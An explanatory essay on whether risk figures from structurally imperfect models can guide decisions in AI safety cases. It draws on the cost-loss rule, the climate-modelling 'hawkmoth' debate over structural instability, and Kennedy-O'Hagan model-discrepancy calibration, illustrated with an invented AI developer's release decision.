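# Quantitative risk estimates from structurally imperfect models in safety cases

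## Risk figures in safety cases and when a decision can use them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice comes from engineering fields such as aviation, rail and nuclear power, and researchers and developers are now adapting it to AI. A safety case may include a risk figure, which is a number or distribution for the probability or size of a harm within a given period, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe in a year. Analysts calculate this figure from a risk model, the set of events, dependencies and parameters that they believe connect a source of danger to the harm.

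Risk models leave out some processes, treat events as independent when they may not be, and include only the dangers that somebody thought of. The people who build them generally know this, so a board or a regulator may have to decide whether to act on a precise number from a model that its own builders consider structurally wrong. Climate scientists, statisticians and philosophers have debated the same problem about probabilities of future climate, and much of the careful thinking on it comes from them.

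### From evidence to a number

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing, such as "this model cannot carry out a cyberattack unaided". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as test results or a simulation. The argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. For example, if testers spent three weeks trying to get the model to carry out an attack and failed, the evidence shows only that those attempts failed. To establish the claim, the safety case also needs an argument that the testers' skill and tools matched those of anyone who will use the model later. A critic can accept every test result and still reject that argument.

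In a classical safety case, as Lee and colleagues describe it, engineers start from a precise specification. They look for hazards with methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. They then split a top claim like "the aircraft control system is acceptably safe" into smaller claims about components, processes and operating conditions. The same inputs produce the same outputs, so the justification largely stands until the next design change. This approach is harder to apply to AI systems. Developers discover a model's capabilities after training, its behaviour shifts with prompts and fine-tuning, and an outside supplier may update the underlying model without telling the firm whose product depends on it. Any list of hazards drawn up before release is therefore provisional.

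A risk figure comes from a risk model. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that risk modelling should combine scenario building, which sets out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, with risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They argue that both are needed because estimates alone are incomplete and scenarios alone cannot support real trade-offs. They treat a capability test score as an input to the risk model, whose output must be in units of likelihood and harm. A regulator may compare that output with a tolerability threshold, which is the probability of harm above which the decision maker would not proceed. A developer may use it as evidence in a safety case.

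A small case shows the arithmetic; the case and all its numbers are invented. A developer wants to release an AI system and worries about one kind of catastrophe in the year after release. Its analysts draw a single pathway with three steps. They put the probability of a determined attempt at misuse at 0.1, the probability that the safeguards fail given such an attempt at 0.01, and the probability of catastrophe given that failure at 0.1. Multiplying gives

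0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. With several pathways the analysts would multiply along each one and add the results, provided the pathways are rare enough for overlaps not to matter. Real AI risk models have more steps and draw on tests and expert estimates, but the output has the same form.

In the safety case, the developer might claim that "the probability of catastrophe in the first year is below 1 in 1,000" and cite the model's estimate of 0.0001 as evidence. The developer must then argue that the model is good enough to support this claim, and an error in the model's form undermines that step.

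### Chance, parameter uncertainty and structural error

Chance is the most familiar source of uncertainty. A tossed coin lands heads about half the time, and studying its past tosses does not help predict the next one. In *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*, Katzav, Thompson and colleagues treat a 40% chance of rain tomorrow as the same kind of uncertainty, because it seems to refer to tendencies or frequencies in the weather itself. They distinguish this from a person's confidence and from the strength of the evidence for a hypothesis, which a probability can also express. A catastrophe that has never happened has no observed frequency, so a risk figure for one is mostly a statement of confidence or evidential support, even when it looks like a statement about chance.

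Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right values to put into a model whose form is taken as given. For example, a driver estimates how long a 60-kilometre trip will take by dividing the distance by the average speed. If that speed could be anywhere from 50 to 70 kilometres an hour, the trip could take between 51 and 72 minutes. Better traffic data would narrow the range.

Structural error is a difference in form between the model and the world, such as a missing process, pathway or dependence. Suppose the route includes a 30-minute ferry crossing that the driver's formula leaves out. At an average road speed of 60 kilometres an hour, the trip takes 90 minutes, well outside the range. The driver can make the formula give 90 minutes by entering a speed of 40 kilometres an hour. The adjusted formula then matches every past trip, which hides the missing ferry. But for a 120-kilometre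 trip with the same ferry, it gives 180 minutes when the journey takes 150.

In *An Assessment of the Foundational Assumptions in High-Resolution Climate Projections*, a critique of the British climate projections known as UKCP09, Frigg, Smith and Stainforth make the general point that if a model's equations have the wrong form, no adjustment of its parameters will remove the resulting difference from reality. They note that in the climate model behind the projections, mountain ranges like the Andes are too smooth and too short, and small chains of volcanic islands are missing. They also suggest that the parameters of such a model are arguably indeterminate rather than uncertain, because no ideal set of values would make it adequate for all predictive purposes. The driver's formula has the same problem, since the best speed to enter depends on the trip.

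Both kinds of problem occur in the developer's three-step model. Whether the safeguards fail in one or three of every hundred attempts is a parameter question, which more testing can help answer. But attackers who fail the first time may learn from it and try again, in which case a single fixed probability of failure is the wrong form. The system might also cause a catastrophe with no attacker involved, which the model leaves out. The analysts could run their calculation a million times with different values for the three parameters and get a wide spread of figures, but none would include the risk of a catastrophe without an attacker.

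### Adequate for what?

Every model has structural error, since a model without any would have to duplicate the system. Anyone who finds such an error in a risk model therefore still has to ask whether it matters for the model's intended use.

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2009) took this approach to climate models in *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*. Elisabeth Lloyd had argued that instances of fit between the models' output and observations confirm the models. Parker replied that such fit might instead confirm the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* gives the example of a model that one might trust for the rise in global temperature by 2100 but not for global rainfall in the same year. These two judgements are consistent. Likewise, the formula with the false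 speed of 40 is adequate for the usual 60-kilometre trip but misleading for most others.

The purpose of a risk figure needs to be quite specific. "Estimating the risk" is too vague to check a model against. A model whose estimate is off by a factor of five may still be adequate for telling whether the yearly probability is above or below 0.001, but an insurer setting a premium could not accept an error of that size. Whether a figure is adequate also depends on who uses it. An analyst who knows which pathways are missing from the model can use a figure that would mislead a board that sees only the number.

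A safety case has to show that models built in the same way can usually put the risk on the correct side of a threshold, because even a very poor model may do so once by chance. A year without a catastrophe does not show that the model was right. If the threshold is an annual probability of 0.001 and the true probability is 0.01, ten times higher, the year will still pass without a catastrophe 99% of the time.

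Joel Katzav has doubted whether anyone can show that a climate model is adequate for a given purpose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that it is far from clear which observable results could establish this, and that climate models can at most provide a range of possible futures. The encyclopedia replies that the method works elsewhere in science, for instance with ideal gas models, so whether it works depends on the case. Catastrophes are a difficult case because nobody can release the same system a thousand times and count the disasters. The evidence has to come from tests of single steps, from near misses, or from the record of similar models on more common harms, and each of these needs an argument that what held there will also hold for the catastrophe.

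Frigg and colleagues reject the argument that decision makers should use inadequate climate projections because they have to use something and the projections are the best available. They argue that a tool inadequate for the purpose is not the best available, and that policy would do better with information that is less desirable but deserves trust. This seems right, but a developer that discards a risk figure still has to release or delay, and either choice commits it to some view of the risk, if only a rough one.

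### The cost-loss rule

How much error is acceptable depends on the decision. The simplest illustration is the cost-loss model from weather forecasting, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to Ångström in 1922. A user is sensitive to one adverse event, such as ice on a road. Protective action costs C whether or not the road freezes. Without protection, the user loses L if it freezes and nothing otherwise.

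| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability of the event. The precaution costs C for certain, and doing nothing costs pL on average. The user who wants the lower average cost should therefore take the precaution when pL is greater than C, which is to say when

p > C/L.

Suppose that gritting a road costs a council £500 and an icy night without grit costs £20,000. The ratio of the first cost to the second is 0.025, so the council should grit whenever the chance of ice exceeds 2.5%. If the chance is exactly 2.5%, either choice will do. The council does not need to know whether the chance is 10% or 60%, because it should grit in both cases.

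The cost-loss rule assumes that the precaution removes the whole loss, that cost and loss are measured on one scale, and that the user cares about the average outcome. A council that faces the decision on a hundred nights each winter can defend the last assumption by pointing to its accounts at the end of the season. A developer facing one irreversible catastrophe cannot average over many such decisions and needs a more general justification. This is usually expected-utility theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the standard model of decision under uncertainty. In this theory, a decision maker gives each possible state of the world a probability and each consequence a utility, then picks the action with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. The cost-loss rule is the case with two actions and two states.

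Katzav and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a bad probability causes harm through a decision of this sort. A forecaster runs a weather model five times to predict whether it will rain at a certain place at 4pm in ten days' time. None of the runs shows rain, so the forecast gives a 0% chance. The forecaster knows that forecasts so far ahead are not fully reliable, but an organiser of an outdoor event might still take the zero at face value and make no plans for rain. A zero is especially dangerous under the cost-loss rule because it rules out every precaution that costs anything. Even a perfect model could easily produce this result. If the true chance of rain were 10%, five independent runs would all be dry about 59% of the time (0.9^5). An organiser who can hire a marquee for a twentieth of the loss from a washed-out event has a threshold of 5%, and cannot infer much from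 five dry runs about whether the chance of rain is above or below it.

For the invented developer, delaying the release costs 1 unit and removes the risk, while a catastrophe costs 1,000 units. The threshold C/L is therefore 0.001. The risk model gives a probability of 0.0001, which is below the threshold, so under the rule the developer should release. Releasing has an expected cost of 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 units, compared with 1 unit for delay.

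Release remains the better option unless the model understates the risk by more than a factor of ten. The two options tie at a true probability of 0.001, and delay is better above that. At 0.002, for example, the expected loss is 2 units from release and still 1 unit from delay. If the model overstates the risk, the case for release is even stronger. A pathway missing from the model would add its own probability to the total, and that probability would have to exceed 0.0009 to make delay better. This is nine times the combined probability of everything the analysts included.

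Suppose instead that delay causes a loss of 100 units, perhaps because people already depend on the system. The threshold rises to 0.1. If the same model gives the same figure of 0.0001, and that figure is again too low by a factor of ten, the true probability is 0.001. The expected loss from release is then 1 unit, compared with 100 from delay, so the error doesn't change the decision. If delay causes a loss of only 0.2 units, an error of a little over twofold is enough to make release the wrong choice.

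| Cost of delay | Threshold C/L | Model's figure | Probability after a tenfold correction | Understatement at which the options tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1,000-fold |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10-fold |
| 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2-fold |

The estimate of the loss L needs as much scrutiny as the probability. Because the rule compares pL with C, underestimating L tenfold has the same effect as underestimating the probability tenfold. If the loss from a catastrophe would be 10,000 units, the threshold in the original case drops to 0.0001 and the options tie, even with no error in the risk model. The assumption that delay removes the whole risk has the opposite effect, because it favours delay. If delay removes only half the risk, then with the original value of L it is worthwhile only when the probability exceeds 0.002.

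### Three strengths of "decision-relevant"

A risk figure is decision-relevant if it is fit to guide a particular choice. People use the term in at least three senses, which differ considerably in how much they require of the model.

On the most demanding reading, a decision-maker can use the probabilities in a standard expected-utility calculation. Frigg and colleagues reserve the word "trustworthy" for forecasts that a rational person could act on by applying the ordinary rules of probability. They expect such forecasts to be robust and reliable. If the developer's 0.0001 were trustworthy, the developer could use it at any of the thresholds in the table, and an insurer could price a policy from it.

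A risk figure can also settle a decision without being trustworthy, if no plausible error would reverse that decision. With a threshold of 0.1, the developer only needs to be sure that its estimate of 0.0001 is not a thousand times too low. With a threshold of 0.001, it needs to be sure that the estimate is not ten times too low. Parameter error alone could make it that low, because the model multiplies three probabilities, and if each is really 2.15 times as high as the analysts assumed, the risk is about ten times as high. Missing pathways could add to the error. Varying the parameters gives some idea of how large a parameter error is plausible, but it cannot put a limit on structural error, which requires some other source of knowledge about the system.

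The least demanding use of risk figures is diagnostic, where they only help to rank options or find weak points. Suppose analysts compare two safeguard designs and estimate a risk of 0.0001 for the first and 0.0003 for the second. If the model understates both risks tenfold, the first design is still better, because multiplying both figures by the same factor does not change their order. Other structural errors can still reverse the ranking. Suppose the model omits a pathway with a probability of 0.0005 that the first design leaves open and the second closes. The true figures are then 0.0006 and 0.0003, so the second design is safer.

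According to Frigg and colleagues, projections can be relevant to decisions only if people believe they are "solid enough to bet on". They think nobody can offer projections for use in decisions while maintaining that those projections hold only inside the model. They accept that there may be good scientific reasons to construct probability forecasts and criticize only their direct use in decision support, so the criticism does not affect a good deal of diagnostic work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Eric Winsberg and William Mark Goodwin think the criticism overstates the limits of such projections.

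The betting test is a good one, but it must specify the odds. Someone may bet that the developer's true risk is below 0.1 and refuse to bet that it is below 0.001. A figure is trustworthy if we are ready to bet at the odds it implies, and decisive if we are ready to bet at the odds set by C/L, which may be far from the figure. An argument can therefore show that a model's probabilities are not trustworthy without undermining decisions whose threshold is far enough from the figure. For the invented developer, that would mean putting less weight on the 0.0001 and more on the claim that the risk is below 0.001, with reasons to think that the model's estimate is not ten times too low.

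## Whether a small structural error can ruin a probability forecast

The developer's case for release depends on the claim that its risk model does not understate the danger more than tenfold. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of his Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue that even the slightest structural error compromises the ability of a nonlinear model, in which effects are not proportional to their causes, to give decision-relevant probabilities. For such models, they reject the inference that a model closely resembling the real world must give a figure close to the real probability, which they call the closeness-to-goodness link. The developer might naturally use this inference to defend its claim.

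"Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices" presents its argument as a story with three characters. The Demon, based on an intelligence that Laplace imagined in 1814, knows a system's true equations and exact present state, and can calculate anything. His Senior Apprentice also knows the true equations but can measure the present state only roughly. The Freshman Apprentice has the same rough measurements, and his equations are slightly wrong. Their task is to forecast the number of fish in a pond.

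### A perfect model and an uncertain start

Let x be the number of fish as a share of the most that the pond can hold. The Freshman's model is the logistic map, a well-known equation for population growth:

x next week = 4x(1 − x).

A pond at 0.3 of its capacity goes to 0.84 after one week and 0.54 after two. The table shows its density over ten weeks. The first two columns of densities use the Freshman's equation, with starting points that differ by 0.001. The last column uses the pond's true equation, described below.

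| Week | Model, from 0.300 | Model, from 0.301 | True equation, from 0.300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.347 |

By week 8 the gap between the first two columns has grown from 0.001 to 0.271. This map doubles a small gap every week on average, which would turn 0.001 into 0.256 after eight weeks. This is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions, or popularly the butterfly effect. Since nobody can count the fish exactly, a single density can't be forecast many weeks ahead.

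The Senior Apprentice deals with this by using a distribution of starting points. She takes 1,024 possible densities scattered around her measurement, runs each forward under the true equation, and counts how many end up in each of 32 equal intervals, or bins. If 100 of them land in a bin, she gives that bin a probability of about 10%. This works because the real pond's density is, as far as she can tell, another draw from the same distribution, and it obeys the same equation. As the densities spread out, her forecast becomes vaguer but not misleading.

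In *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, Bradley, Frigg and colleagues test such forecasts by having a betting house set its odds from them. When the house uses the true equation, bettors who know no more than the house do not make consistently huge gains.

### An error of half a percentage point

The pond in the story actually follows a different equation:

x next week = (1 − ε)·4x(1 − x) + (16ε/5)·x(1 − 2x² + x³), with ε = 0.1.

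The true equation looks unlike the Freshman's, but the two give almost the same results after one week. If y is the Freshman's prediction, 4x(1 − x), the true value is y − 0.02y(1 − y). The difference is greatest when y is 0.5, where it is only 0.005. For example, at x = 0.85344 the Freshman predicts 0.5003 and the true value is 0.4953. The accepted manuscript has a sign error in the true equation. The form used here matches the reported numbers and comes from a critique, *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2018).

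Frigg and colleagues gave both apprentices the same cloud of 1,024 starting points. The two forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but were almost completely separate after eight. The Senior's forecast still covered the true density, while the Freshman's gave high probabilities to densities that did not occur and very low probabilities to those that did. Exact measurement would not have prevented this. The last column of the table shows that even when the model starts from exactly the right density, it is far from the true density by week 10. Erica Thompson named this kind of failure the hawkmoth effect in 2013, by analogy with the butterfly effect.

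A single starting point could have been unlucky, so they repeated the comparison for 2,048 starting distributions. They measured the disagreement at week 8 with relative entropy, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when the forecasts match and could reach about 10.4 in this set-up. The Freshman's forecast was close to the Senior's in only about a quarter of the cases. In almost half, the relative entropy was 7 or more, which means the probabilities differed by an average factor of about 1,100 or more.

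A structurally imperfect model can also get coarser questions wrong. In an earlier version of the story, in *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2013), the pond's owner bets on whether it will be more or less than half full in eight weeks. His model gives "more than half" a probability of almost 0, while the true equation gives about 0.9. This matters for the developer, who needs to know only which side of a threshold the risk lies on. If the developer's model could be this wrong, a probability it put near zero might really be 0.9, and even a thousandfold margin would not be enough.

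### The Pond Casino

The Freshman then opens a casino that takes bets on the pond's density four weeks ahead, a lead time at which his forecasts still look close to the Senior's. He pays the reciprocal of his probability, so a winning £1 bet on an event he rates at 0.1 returns £10. Nine punters arrive with £1,000 each. The first always stakes a tenth of his wealth on events the casino rates above 0.5, the second on events between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on down to events below 1/256. They know nothing about fish and choose their bets only by the odds.

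After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine bettors had increased their money at least tenfold and two had lost all of it. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1,000,000 and ran it 2,048 times, each time from a different starting distribution. Most of the casinos failed after a few rounds, and the last failed after 40.

The losses are so large because the average payout per £1 staked is the true probability divided by the casino's estimate. Suppose the casino estimates an event's probability at 0.001 when it is really 0.1. A £1 stake then wins £1,000 one time in ten, or £100 on average. If the casino makes the opposite mistake and estimates 0.1 for an event with a probability of 0.001, it gains at most the £1 staked. Two distributions can look alike on a graph and still differ a hundredfold in their tails, and that difference is enough to ruin a casino that pays reciprocal odds or an insurer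 of rare disasters.

Frigg and colleagues tentatively suggest a remedy in which the Freshman shortens his odds by treating no event as less likely than some minimum. With a minimum of 0.05 only two punters still won, with 0.1 only one did, and with 0.2 none did. The numbers behind these odds no longer add up like probabilities, and they leave open what decision rule should go with them. The remedy would be useless to the developer. With a minimum of 0.05 for catastrophe, the cost-loss rule would give release an expected cost of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, against 1 for delay. Any minimum above 0.001 would give release a higher expected cost than delay for every system the developer assessed, however good the evidence.

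### From the pond to other models

The general argument can be written in five premises:

1. The model is nonlinear, and its equations differ at least slightly from those of the real system.
2. Unless the system is structurally stable, a small difference of this kind can produce a large difference in the probabilities.
3. Nobody has shown that the systems of interest are structurally stable, and mathematical results suggest that we should not assume it.
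4. Without knowing the truth, users cannot tell the ruined forecasts from the good ones.
5. Nobody should set bets, premiums or policies by probabilities that may be badly wrong in ways they cannot detect.

Therefore, until someone shows that the system is stable, the model's probabilities are not decision-relevant.

Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, condenses the argument to three steps, which roughly match premises 1 to 3, and treats the first as uncontroversial. Premises 4 and 5 concern the user. "Decision-relevant" here has its most demanding meaning, that people should bet at the odds the model implies.

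The critics mostly attack premises 2 and 3. Winsberg has criticized the argument, first with Goodwin and later with Nabergall and Navas. The dispute is partly political. *An antidote for hawkmoths*, a 2017 draft by Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, described its target as "climate-skeptical arguments". The demon paper states that its doubts about detailed local projections are no reason to doubt the reality or risks of human-caused climate change.

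### What structural stability does and does not show

A system is structurally stable if every small enough change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its trajectories intact, as if the pattern were drawn on a rubber sheet that could stretch but not tear. Andronov and Pontrjagin gave the first definition in 1937, for systems in two dimensions. Their definition requires that for every distance ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if the added terms and their first derivatives are smaller than δ, a continuous and reversible deformation turns the old trajectories into the new ones without moving any point by more than ε.

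This condition is so strict that a system can fail it in harmless ways. An ideal pendulum without friction swings forever, and its trajectory, plotted as position against speed, is a closed loop. The slightest friction turns the loop into a spiral that ends at rest. Stretching cannot turn a loop into a spiral, so the frictionless pendulum is not structurally stable. But if friction reduces the size of the swing by 1% over a thousand swings, the frictionless equation predicts the size of the first hundred to within about 0.1%.

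Nabergall and colleagues make the same point about the solar system, whose structural instability does not spoil astronomers' predictions. They therefore object to comparing structural instability with the butterfly effect. In its usual strong form, sensitivity to initial conditions means that almost all nearby starting points lead far away, with the gap growing exponentially. A system is structurally unstable if, however small the changes we allow, at least one of them breaks its pattern of behaviour. That change may do little damage, and do it slowly, while all the others do none. The modern definition does not mention distance, so it cannot be used to work out how large an error will be.

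Lam answers that a model may be useless for a projection if its long-run behaviour settles into a different pattern from the climate's, whether or not its errors grow like those of a chaotic system. This defends the word "can" in premise 2, which the critics already accept, but does not show how often the damage is serious.

Premise 3 relies on theorems about how common structural stability is. Peixoto showed in 1962 that structurally stable systems are dense among smooth flows on a suitable two-dimensional surface, meaning that there is one arbitrarily close to any such flow. Smale showed in 1966 that some systems have no structurally stable system near them, so density does not hold in general. Mathematicians later found exact conditions for structural stability, and Frigg and colleagues note that available results suggest the systems of interest do not meet them. Frigg and colleagues call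 the step from structural instability to diverging probability forecasts a plausibility argument and say they know of no rigorous proof.

Nabergall and colleagues reply that density has little to do with likelihood. Fractions are dense among the real numbers, but a number picked at random from an interval has zero probability of being a fraction. Smale's theorem therefore does not imply that most systems are unstable. Lam agrees that "most" has no clear meaning here, since there is no natural way to assign probabilities over the infinite-dimensional space of possible systems. He still thinks the theorem strongly suggests that we should not presume climate models are stable, though it allows whole classes of them to be.

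Frigg and colleagues object to the suggestion that forecasters should average over all possible models, because nobody knows how to define this class or how to put a non-arbitrary probability measure on it. The objection is fair, but the lack of such a measure also means that nobody can claim that most models near the true one give bad forecasts.

The theorems do not cover the pond example. The theorems for maps concern equations that can be run backwards, and the logistic map cannot be, because 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. The critics seem to be right that the theorems support very little of the argument. But the simulations do not depend on the theorems, so the pond example has to be judged separately.

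### How typical is the pond?

The critics also object that the true equation in the pond was an odd choice. Nabergall and colleagues prove that one can scale down any bounded function and add it to a model like the Freshman's while keeping the largest one-week error below any chosen limit. The models that are "close" in this sense therefore include some that go badly wrong and, they argue, others that stay near the original for ever. It is no surprise that a bad one exists, and anyone drawing conclusions for climate science would have to show that real modelling errors resemble it.

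They also doubt that the largest one-week error is a good measure of closeness, because two equations can differ very little over one week and still represent different physical processes. They point out that the sign error in one of the earlier papers raises the largest one-week difference from 0.005 to 0.04, and that nobody had noticed the error by looking at the formula. They also incorrectly simplify the difference between the two maps to a curve that peaks at x = 0.5, where the maps agree exactly, although their maximum of 0.005 is correct.

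The pond example seems less odd than they suggest. A map that doubles errors every week will magnify almost any persistent error. An error of 0.005 in the first week, doubled seven times, would reach 0.64 by week 8, and each later week adds a new error. An ordinary structural change of that size would therefore probably ruin a forecast of a single trajectory. The two forecast distributions, though, separate only if the starting distribution is narrow. If the uncertainty about the starting density is much larger than 0.005, both distributions spread over most of the range before the structural error can separate them. On this reasoning, the effect of a structural error depends on how quickly the system magnifies errors, how many steps the forecast covers, and how large the structural error is compared with the error in the starting point.

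These conditions hold in some real forecasts. Nabergall and colleagues accept that structural error dominates the growth of errors in weather forecasting. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy came ashore, a European model predicted very accurately that it would hit New York, while an American model predicted that it would go out to sea. The difference between the models mattered more than the uncertainty about the starting weather. But Nabergall and colleagues also cite climate modellers, who report that small changes in structure usually do not change a model's climate much. They conclude that the evidence has to be examined case by case. This is a sensible conclusion about premise 3, and it greatly weakens the demand that every user of a nonlinear model first prove its stability.

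### Whether users would notice

Premise 4 is true of a single forecast. When the Freshman makes one, he cannot tell from his model whether it is among the good quarter. Over many forecasts, he can check with an out-of-sample test, which compares forecasts with outcomes that nobody used to build or tune the model. For example, a casino that goes bust within 40 rounds has also learned in that time that its odds are wrong, because events it rated at one in a thousand keep happening. Frigg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that users may be able to tell good forecasts from bad when a system keeps returning to similar states.

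Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against outcomes every day, but climate scientists projecting the 2080s cannot, and neither can a developer modelling a catastrophe that has never happened. The hawkmoth argument is therefore most worrying where outcomes are rare or far off, which is also where people most want a model to make up for the lack of past outcomes.

### Long-run averages

Winsberg and Goodwin dispute the argument's relevance to climate projections. Many of these projections describe averages over years, whereas the Freshman forecasts the density in a given week. One could instead forecast how often the pond will be more than 90% full, which under the logistic map is about 20% of weeks, almost regardless of the starting density.

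The Freshman may do well on questions of this sort. By week 16 his forecast and the Senior's overlap again, and by week 32 both look much like the long-run distribution of the logistic map. The two forecasts therefore disagree in the middle period, after the errors have grown and before both clouds have spread over the whole range.

Frigg and colleagues reply that similar equations need not have similar long-run distributions, so this pair of equations may agree in the pond only by luck. They add that the climate has no fixed long-run distribution to settle into while greenhouse gases accumulate. These replies show that averages can go wrong, but they are not evidence that averages usually do. Lam cites Hawkins and Sutton's finding that, for surface temperature averaged over decades, differences between models tend to outweigh the climate's natural variability at longer lead times. Averaging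 therefore does not remove structural error, though a difference between models in a decadal average is much less severe than the complete separation of forecasts in the pond.

### What remains of the argument

In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) maintain that the criticisms by Winsberg and his co-authors fail. They restate their claim to say that if a model's dynamics is structurally unstable, structural error places limits in principle on the model's ability to generate decision-relevant probabilities. The 2014 paper had made this claim about any nonlinear model with the slightest structural error. The point about harmless instability, such as that of the pendulum, is more pressing for the narrower claim, because the limits may be too remote to affect the decision at hand.

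Others take positions in between. *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, a preprint by Bschir and Braunack-Mayer (2018), has the subtitle "not all Hawkmoths are Ugly". Lam rejects structural stability as a precondition for using a model, since it might disqualify most climate models. He asks instead for reasons to think that the particular projection is stable enough for its purpose and does not depend on some fragile feature of the equations. A modeller can begin to meet this requirement by changing the form of the model and checking whether the answer to the user's question changes.

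The pond is a single counterexample, but that is enough to prove that similar equations do not guarantee similar forecasts. How often this failure matters is still disputed, and the theorems on structural stability do not settle it. The fact that a model is close to reality but slightly wrong is therefore not enough for a developer to defend its figure or for a critic to dismiss it.

In the developer's model, small errors in the three probabilities stay small. If each is 1% too low, their product is only about 3% too low, because nothing in the calculation feeds back on itself. Whether real AI risk models behave like this product or like the pond is a separate question. Lam's requirement would have the analysts change the model's form as well. If a determined attacker gets four tries at the safeguards instead of one, each with a 0.01 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds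 is about 0.039. The risk of catastrophe then rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 × 0.039 × 0.1 = 0.00039, which is still below the threshold of 0.001. But if the attacker learns from failure, so that the chance of success doubles with each try from 0.01 to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, the probability that at least one try succeeds is about 0.143, and the risk is 0.00143. Release then has an expected loss of 1.43 units against 1 for delay, so the developer should wait, even though the first try still has a 0.01 chance of success.

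## Correcting a model's probabilities for the model's own error

Forecasters who cannot remove a structural error may still be able to estimate its size and allow for it. In 2001 the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a way to do this that has strongly influenced work with computer simulations. In its simplest form,

observation = model output at its best parameters + discrepancy + measurement error.

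The discrepancy term is a random quantity that represents the model's own error, which remains even with the best choice of parameters. The forecaster gives it a probability distribution, as with any other unknown, which widens the forecast and may shift it.

For the driver who forgot the ferry, a road speed of 60 kilometres an hour with a discrepancy of 30 minutes fits the usual trip exactly, but so does the false speed of 40 with no discrepancy. The two combinations give different times for longer trips, but the driver can't distinguish them using only trips of the usual length. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, and according to *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018), it came up in the published discussion of Kennedy and O'Hagan's paper. Li and Xiong (2026) explain in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* that the problem arises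 because, unless the forecaster restricts the discrepancy in some way, every value of the parameters has a discrepancy that makes the model fit.

### What the forecaster has to specify

Rougier and Goldstein (2014), in *Climate simulators and climate projections*, list what a climate forecaster must specify, including a distribution for the best parameters, a variance for the measurement error, and a variance for the discrepancy in each output, such as the temperature of one region in one decade. The forecaster must also specify covariances, which describe how errors in different outputs vary together. The average discrepancy is usually zero, because the forecaster can build any known bias into the model.

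The covariances between past and future errors determine how much the forecaster can learn from the past. Suppose a model's temperatures for the last few decades were 1 degree too low. The forecaster had given the discrepancy a standard deviation of 1 degree in both the past and the future, and natural variability and measurement error add a variance of 0.25. If the correlation between the past and future discrepancies is ρ, the forecaster should raise the future forecast by

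ρ × 1/(1 + 0.25) × 1 degree = 0.8ρ degrees.

A correlation of 1 raises the forecast by 0.8 degrees and reduces the standard deviation of the remaining discrepancy from 1 to 0.45, while a correlation of zero changes neither. Past temperatures alone are not enough to determine which correlation is right, because it concerns errors that have not happened yet.

Climate modellers commonly shift a model's temperatures so that their average for 1980 to 1999 matches the observed average, and then apply the same shift to its future temperatures. Rougier and Goldstein show that this is a special case of the discrepancy method, in which the forecaster treats the model's error as a fixed offset and ignores every other kind of error.

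### A straight line fitted to a curve

A small example shows what happens when the forecaster leaves the discrepancy out, and how it can fail when the forecaster puts it in. Suppose the truth is y = x². An analyst who doesn't know this uses the model y = bx, and has exact data spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1. The value of b that minimizes the average squared error is the average of x³ divided by the average of x², which is

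(1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75.

The typical (root-mean-square) error of this line over the data is about 0.11. The analyst treats these errors as random noise and uses the line to forecast y at x = 2. The forecast is 1.5 and the true value is 4, so the error is 2.5, about 22 times the typical error in the data.

More data make the analyst more confident in this wrong answer. In Bayesian inference, the analyst starts with a probability for each value of b, multiplies it by the probability of the data given that value, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If b = 0.75 and b = 0.70 start out equally probable, 0.75 is about 28 times as probable as 0.70 after 100 observations and about 300 trillion times as probable after 1,000. The standard deviation of the analyst's distribution for the line's height at x = 2 falls from about 0.04 after 100 observations to about 0.004 after 10,000, while the distribution's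 centre stays near 1.5.

The calculation compares values of b only with each other, and every value gives a straight line, so it finds the least bad line with great precision. Such a model is misspecified, meaning that the analyst gave the truth no probability. Nearing and Gupta (2017), in *Information vs. Uncertainty as the Foundation for a Science of Environmental Modeling*, point out that Bayesian inference converges on a true model only if the analyst gave one a positive prior probability. They consider this unrealistic for any environmental model and conclude that scientists should stop trying to measure uncertainty and instead ask whether the data contain information that could improve the model.

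In this example the data do contain such information, because the line is too high everywhere below x = 0.75 and too low everywhere above it. Random noise would not produce this pattern, and a plot of the errors would make it obvious. Rougier and Goldstein recommend that a climate modeller who finds unexpectedly large errors improve the discrepancy term before making any projections of the quantity concerned.

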